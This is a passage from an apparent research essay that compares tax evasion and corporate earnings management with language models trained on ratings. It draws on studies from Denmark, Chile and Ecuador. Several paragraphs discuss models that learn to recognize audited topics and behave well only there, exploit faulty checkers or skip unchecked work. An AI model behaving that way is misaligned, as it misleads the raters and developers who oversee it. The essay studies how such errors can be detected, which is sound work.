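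Audits can also create a contrast between topics if their results count towards the training reward. Suppose raters catch 2% of errors everywhere, and the developer has experts check one part in ten in a randomly chosen half of the topics. Verifiability in those topics rises to about 12%. By the removal formula with *β* = 3, an initial error rate of 20% would fall to about 15% in the audited topics and 19% in the others. Difficulty can't explain this difference, because the audited topics were chosen at random. But the difference is small, and experts would have to mark about 1,300 parts from each group at the end of training to detect it reliably, even without allowing for variation between training runs. If the policy learns to recognize audited topics, it may behave well only there. The result would then show that checking affects errors, but not how the policy behaves when nobody checks.

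The best way to choose which answers to audit may be different for training than for measuring errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model mostly graded its own answers during training, but the researchers supplied correct labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented collapse when the researchers selected the problems deliberately, but not when they selected them at random. A developer who can run only a few audits may have to divide them, using some where errors seem likely and others on a random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

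## What accounting and tax records show about people

Tax authorities and company auditors can't check everything either. They compare some figures with outside records and have to accept others largely on trust, and the people who supply the figures have money at stake. Researchers have studied where these people misreport, in one case by randomly choosing which of tens of thousands of taxpayers would be audited.

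### Estimates that auditors can't look up

A company's profit for a year differs from the cash it collects because accountants add *accruals*, which assign income and costs to the year they belong to, regardless of when the money moves. Some accruals are easy to check. If a customer receives goods in December and pays in January, the sale belongs to December, and an auditor can write to the customer to confirm it.

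Other accruals are estimates. Suppose customers owe a company $50 million at the end of the year, and the company has to deduct the amount it expects never to collect. Estimating a 2% loss instead of 4% reduces the deduction from $2 million to $1 million, which adds $1 million to profit although no cash has moved. An auditor can compare the estimate with past losses, but nobody knows yet which customers will fail to pay.

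Accounting rules sort *fair values*, estimates of what an asset would sell for, into three levels. A Level 1 value is a quoted price for an identical asset, such as a listed share. A Level 2 value relies on other market data, such as the prices of similar bonds. A Level 3 value depends on important inputs that nobody can observe in a market, so the company supplies its own assumptions. For example, an asset that will pay $10 million in five years is worth $6.8 million if the company discounts the payment at 8% a year, and $6.2 million if it uses 10%. An auditor can redo the arithmetic but may find it hard to prove that 8% is wrong.

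Accountants call the use of such freedom to reach a desired profit *earnings management*. *The impact of abnormal real earnings management to meet earnings* distinguishes two kinds. In accrual-based earnings management, managers exploit the discretion in accounting rules. In real earnings management, they make worse decisions about the timing or scale of business activities, such as putting off maintenance until next year.

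### Where managers manipulate earnings

In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms about clients they believed had tried to manage earnings, and the auditors described 515 attempts. In *How Are Earnings Managed*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2003) sorted the same attempts by method, such as changing when a company records its expenses or revenue.

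The 2002 study looked separately at what managers tried and what auditors made them correct. Where an accounting standard was precise, managers were more likely to arrange transactions to fit it, and auditors were less likely to demand a correction when they did. Where a standard was imprecise, managers were more likely to make attempts that did not involve arranging transactions, and auditors were less likely to demand corrections to those too.

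Precise rules don't always make manipulation easier to stop. One test in the old US lease rules required a company to treat a lease as a purchase if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value. A lease with payments worth 89% could stay off the balance sheet, and an auditor could check that figure exactly and still have no grounds for objecting. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' raters could run a few simple tests on a program and still approve a wrong one.

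The survey covers only attempts that auditors noticed, so it can't show how much manipulation they missed. It also predates 2006, when US standard-setters introduced the three levels of fair value, so it has no data on how managers use Level 3.

Marquardt and Wiedman (2004), in *How Are Earnings Managed*, argue that the drawbacks of manipulating the accounts differ from line to line and that the benefit depends on the occasion. They use this to predict which accruals managers will choose in three situations: selling new shares, buying out the company they manage, and avoiding a reported fall in earnings. Managers who sell shares want earnings to look high, while managers who plan to buy the company want a low price and therefore low earnings. Accounting researchers have found signs that managers do push earnings down before a buyout proposal, which general optimism would not explain.

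### When scrutiny moves the manipulation

In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts and auditing. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) compared the two kinds of earnings management before and after the law. Accrual-based management increased steadily from 1987 until 2002 and then fell significantly. Real earnings management declined before the law and rose significantly after it. Cohen and colleagues concluded that companies had switched methods.

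The law applied to most listed companies at about the same time, and the scandals had already made managers and auditors more cautious. Comparing the years before and after the law therefore can't separate its effect from the effects of other changes.

Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, reports that managers choose between real manipulation, such as cutting spending, and accrual adjustments according to their relative costs. Managers have to cut spending during the year but can adjust accruals after it ends, and Zang found that they adjusted accruals according to how much real manipulation they had already achieved. HKUST (2013), a summary from Zang's university, adds that a suspect company that does little of one kind of manipulation will probably do more of the other. It also cites a survey in which 80%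 of chief financial officers chose lower spending on research, advertising and maintenance as a way to deliver earnings.

Better auditors may cause a similar shift. According to *Is there a trade-off between accrual-based and real earnings management activities*, earlier research suggests that high-quality auditors restrain accrual-based earnings management but inadvertently lead companies to manipulate real activities more. Pham and Duong (2025) use Zang's comparison of costs to study companies seeking a stock-market listing.

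Real earnings management is more like neglect than a hidden error. If a company skips $1 million of maintenance, its machines deteriorate, but its profit really is $1 million higher that year and its accounts are accurate. An auditor who counted only false figures would conclude that the company had become more honest, and a developer who counts only false claims in a model's report could make the same mistake about a model that skips work.

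### Separating manipulation from honest error

Accounting estimates are uncertain even when managers are honest, so a large error in one proves little. According to Becker's summary of an article by the accounting researchers Dechow and Skinner, it has become hard to tell earnings management from ordinary accrual accounting, and they suggest looking at managers' incentives instead.

Honest managers' estimates should err in both directions. Suppose researchers find 100 companies that would have just missed their profit targets with a neutral estimate of unpaid bills, and 70 of their actual estimates turn out to have been too optimistic. If each company were equally likely to err either way, 70 or more would be too optimistic about once in 25,000 tries. The same reasoning applies to the earlier test of whether a chatbot's errors favour what customers want to hear.

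The 100 companies might have suffered the same misfortune, though. In a recession, for example, more customers fail to pay across the economy, and most honest estimates prove too optimistic. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that faced the same conditions without the same incentive, just as a developer needs a model trained to be truthful for comparison.

Share options can give managers opposite incentives. A manager who already holds options gains if the share price rises. When a company grants new options, it usually sets their purchase price at the current share price, so the manager benefits if the share price is low that day. Cohen and colleagues found that unexercised options were associated with more accrual-based manipulation that raised earnings, and new grants with less. Honest mistakes would not obviously vary with the terms of managers' pay, though companies that grant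 many options may differ in other ways that affect their accruals.

Most of this research relies on estimates of manipulation, because outsiders can't see what managers intended. The usual method, based on the Jones model, predicts a company's accruals from facts such as its change in sales and its stock of equipment. Researchers treat the unexplained remainder, called *discretionary accruals*, as possible manipulation.

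The remainder can also reflect honest growth. If a company's annual sales rise from $100 million to $150 million and customers take two months to pay, the amount they owe rises by about $8 million. A model that predicts $5 million leaves $3 million unexplained, although the managers have done nothing wrong. This is an accounting version of the difficulty confound, because fast-growing companies are also likely to sell shares, which gives them a reason to inflate earnings. *The effects of firm growth*, by Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, shows that the effects of growth and performance don't follow a straight line, and proposes corrections for both. The corrected models could still identify earnings management in a sample of companies that had restated their accounts. So a study can correct for honest causes and still detect manipulation, but one that corrects for them badly may find manipulation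 where there is none.

### Random audits in Denmark

Tax researchers can often get better evidence, because tax authorities can choose at random whom to audit or warn. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authorities on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

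Third parties such as employers and banks report some income to the tax authorities. For the rest, such as a plumber's earnings from private customers, the authorities may have only the taxpayer's word. The 2010 working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat* gives evasion rates for both kinds of income.

| | Income that third parties report | Income that only the taxpayer reports |
|---|---|---|
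| Share of all income | 95% | 5% |
| Evasion rate | 0.3% | 37% |
| Evaded, per 1,000 kroner of all income | about 3 | about 18 |

On these figures, roughly 87% of the evasion came from 5% of the income. The published version may put the second rate higher, since Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) cite it to support their statement that the undeclared share of such income "may well exceed 40%" in Denmark, as in Italy. The auditors probably also missed some evasion, especially unrecorded cash payments, so the true gap may be wider.

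The table alone cannot show whether the gap arises because people cheat where they can or because some income is harder to report. A wage earner only has to accept a figure that the employer has already sent, while a plumber has to add up a year of jobs and work out which expenses count. Taxpayers were selected for audit at random, but they were not randomly assigned a kind of income.

Letters threatening an audit help to rule out honest mistakes as the explanation for underreported income. In the 2010 version of their paper, Kleven and colleagues report that people who had been audited later declared substantially more self-reported income. The audits might have taught them the rules, but the letters also raised self-reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. A letter doesn't make a tax return easier to work out. It might make people more careful, but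 if their earlier mistakes had gone in both directions, more care would not have raised declared income on average. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, which gives the sample as 42,784 taxpayers, reports the conclusion that advanced economies have little tax evasion mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, and less because people are morally reluctant to cheat.

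### Paper trails in Chile

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) studies value added tax in Chile, where firms pay 19% of the difference between their sales and the cost of their inputs. If a shop buys goods for 60 pesos and sells them for 100, it owes 19% of 40, or 7.6 pesos. To deduct the 60, the shop needs its supplier's receipt, which also records the supplier's sale. A supplier who hides the sale therefore risks a mismatch with the shop's books. The shop's own customers can't deduct anything, so they have no reason to insist on a receipt.

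The tax authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, saying it had selected them for analysis and could summon them for an audit if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. Over the four months after each mailing, the median VAT payment was 7.6% higher among firms that received the letter. A placebo letter about the authority's website had no detectable effect.

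Pomeranz then compared different lines within the tax returns of 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms. The table shows how much the letter raised the chance that a firm would declare more than in the same month of the previous year.

| Line of the tax return | Another firm keeps a record? | Effect of the letter (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to consumers | No | 1.33 |
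| Sales to other firms | Yes | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Input costs | Yes | 0.16 (not significant) |

The letter had almost no effect on sales to other firms. Pomeranz infers that the paper trail had already discouraged evasion on those sales, which left little to correct. If firms had been hiding equal amounts everywhere, the letter should have had its largest effect there, because an audit can uncover a hidden sale more easily if another firm has a record of it. Differences in size or honesty between firms cannot explain the result, because each firm serves as its own comparison.

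The comparison still depends on an assumption because nobody assigned sales to consumers or firms at random. Pomeranz also could not directly test whether firms took the letter as a warning about retail sales in particular, although interviews before the mailing gave no sign that they would.

A second experiment tested the mechanism. The authority picked 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and told a random half that an audit was coming. During the audits, it collected the names of the firms' trading partners. Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.28 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while the warned firms' clients showed no significant change. Rumours about audits should have affected clients as well, but only suppliers stood to lose when the warned firms began to record their purchases. Because of administrative delays and an earthquake,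 the authority audited only about 27% of the firms, but the share was similar in the warned and unwarned groups.

A developer could learn from Chile not to conclude that ratings have no influence just because errors in some part of a model's work hardly change when raters gain a new tool. The raters may already have had another way of catching those errors.

### Corrected revenue and new costs in Ecuador

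Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what happened when a tax authority gained a check on one line of a return. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's authority compared old corporate tax returns with records from clients, customs, banks and credit card companies. It then e-mailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue than these records showed, asking them to file corrected returns. The first notices, about returns for 2008, mentioned a gap without giving its size, while later ones included the authority's figure.

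| | Told only that there was a gap (2008 returns) | Told the authority's figure (2009 and 2010 returns) |
|---|---|---|
| Notified firms that filed a correction | 19% | 11% and 16% |
| Correcting firms that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 39% and 35% |
| Revenue added per dollar of gap | $0.36 | $0.93 |
| Costs added per dollar of added revenue | $0.94 | $1.03 and $0.99 |

(The last two rows cover the firms that increased their declared revenue.)

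Most firms ignored the notices. Those that responded to a specific figure usually reported revenue close to that figure, and not much more, even though the authority's records were incomplete and true revenue was probably higher. Firms that did not know the figure admitted to much less.

The new revenue brought in little tax because firms also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents per dollar of added revenue across all three years. Among the firms that filed corrections, average revenue rose by $86,036, costs by $80,184 and tax by $1,851. If costs had stayed the same, the tax on that revenue would have been about $18,300. This is closest to the outcome in the 400-part example with 10 checkable errors and 70 uncheckable ones, where the checkable part looked better but the total had not improved.

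The costs could have been genuine. A firm that forgot a whole branch of its business would have left out that branch's revenue and costs. Carrillo and colleagues also argue that some firms deliberately understate both to look small, and 26% of all returns declared lower costs than suppliers and customs had recorded. Adding the missing revenue and costs would then be partly honest.

Several findings count against honest error as the main explanation. Of the firms that raised their revenue, 38% had originally declared none, and a firm is unlikely to forget all its revenue. If firms had overlooked part of their business, that part should have been about as profitable as the rest, but the correlation between the profit rates of the two parts was −0.01. Firms also tended to add costs where the authority would struggle to check them. They raised administrative costs, such as legal and consulting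 fees, more often than production costs, and the line they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs". Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the costs were probably fake, though they can't rule out other explanations entirely.

The notices covered years that were already over, so firms could change only what they reported, not how they had done business. Ecuador is therefore a clearer case of misreporting than the switch to real earnings management. But the tax authority did not choose the notified firms at random, and few of them responded. Carrillo and colleagues relied on comparing returns before and after the notice, a comparison supported by how rarely other firms amended theirs.

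They treat the result as an example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem and cite a similar case in the Philippines, where importers responded to enforcement against one way of avoiding customs duty by using another. They propose limiting deductions to costs that the authority can easily verify and concentrating audits on the lines that no third party reports. A developer might similarly reward only the claims that raters can check, or save expert audits for the rest.

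### Where the comparison with models holds and fails

The comparison holds best for how people respond to a particular check. Firms in Ecuador matched their reports to the figure they knew the tax authority had, much as Egashira and colleagues' policies learned to produce whatever a faulty checker accepted. Both results hold regardless of why the firms or policies behaved this way. The tax studies also support changing what the checker can see, since that gave much stronger evidence than the uneven pattern of evasion alone.

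The incentives differ in a way that matters for skew. Every dollar of income a taxpayer hides saves money unless the authorities find it. In the standard model of evasion that Carrillo and colleagues start from, a taxpayer who hides a dollar keeps the tax *τ* on it with probability 1 − *p* and pays a penalty of *θτ* with probability *p*. If the taxpayer cares only about the average outcome, hiding the dollar pays whenever

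*p* < 1 / (1 + *θ*)

With a penalty equal to the tax evaded (*θ* = 1), that means any chance of detection below 50%.

An investigator who finds tax evasion concentrated in unrecorded income already knows that the taxpayer had a motive. A developer who finds a model's errors concentrated where raters cannot check still has to show that those errors won more approval than honest work would have. When raters miss an error, the model usually gets only the approval that correct work would have received, so hidden errors benefit it only if it cannot do the work correctly, if correct work takes effort it could use elsewhere, or if raters like correct work less.

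People also usually know what they are hiding. Managers who were at a firm when it earned revenue would not forget that it had any. A model may lack the fact it omits, as Wen and colleagues' policy lacked most of each story, so a glaring omission is weaker evidence that it is hiding something. Experimenters can reduce this problem by controlling what a model knows, as Liang and colleagues did with product features.

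Fear of punishment also works differently from training. Danish and Chilean taxpayers changed their returns because of a letter, before any audit took place, but many firms in Ecuador ignored theirs, perhaps because they doubted the authority could enforce it. Training changes a policy through the rewards its outputs receive, whether or not the policy anticipates them or has any concept of being caught. A developer can't expect announcing audits to change what training reinforces unless the audits affect the reward.

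The sample sizes are also less comparable than they look. The 42,784 taxpayers in Denmark mostly made their own decisions, so a pattern across them is evidence about people in general. The same number of answers from one policy is more like a very thorough audit of one taxpayer.
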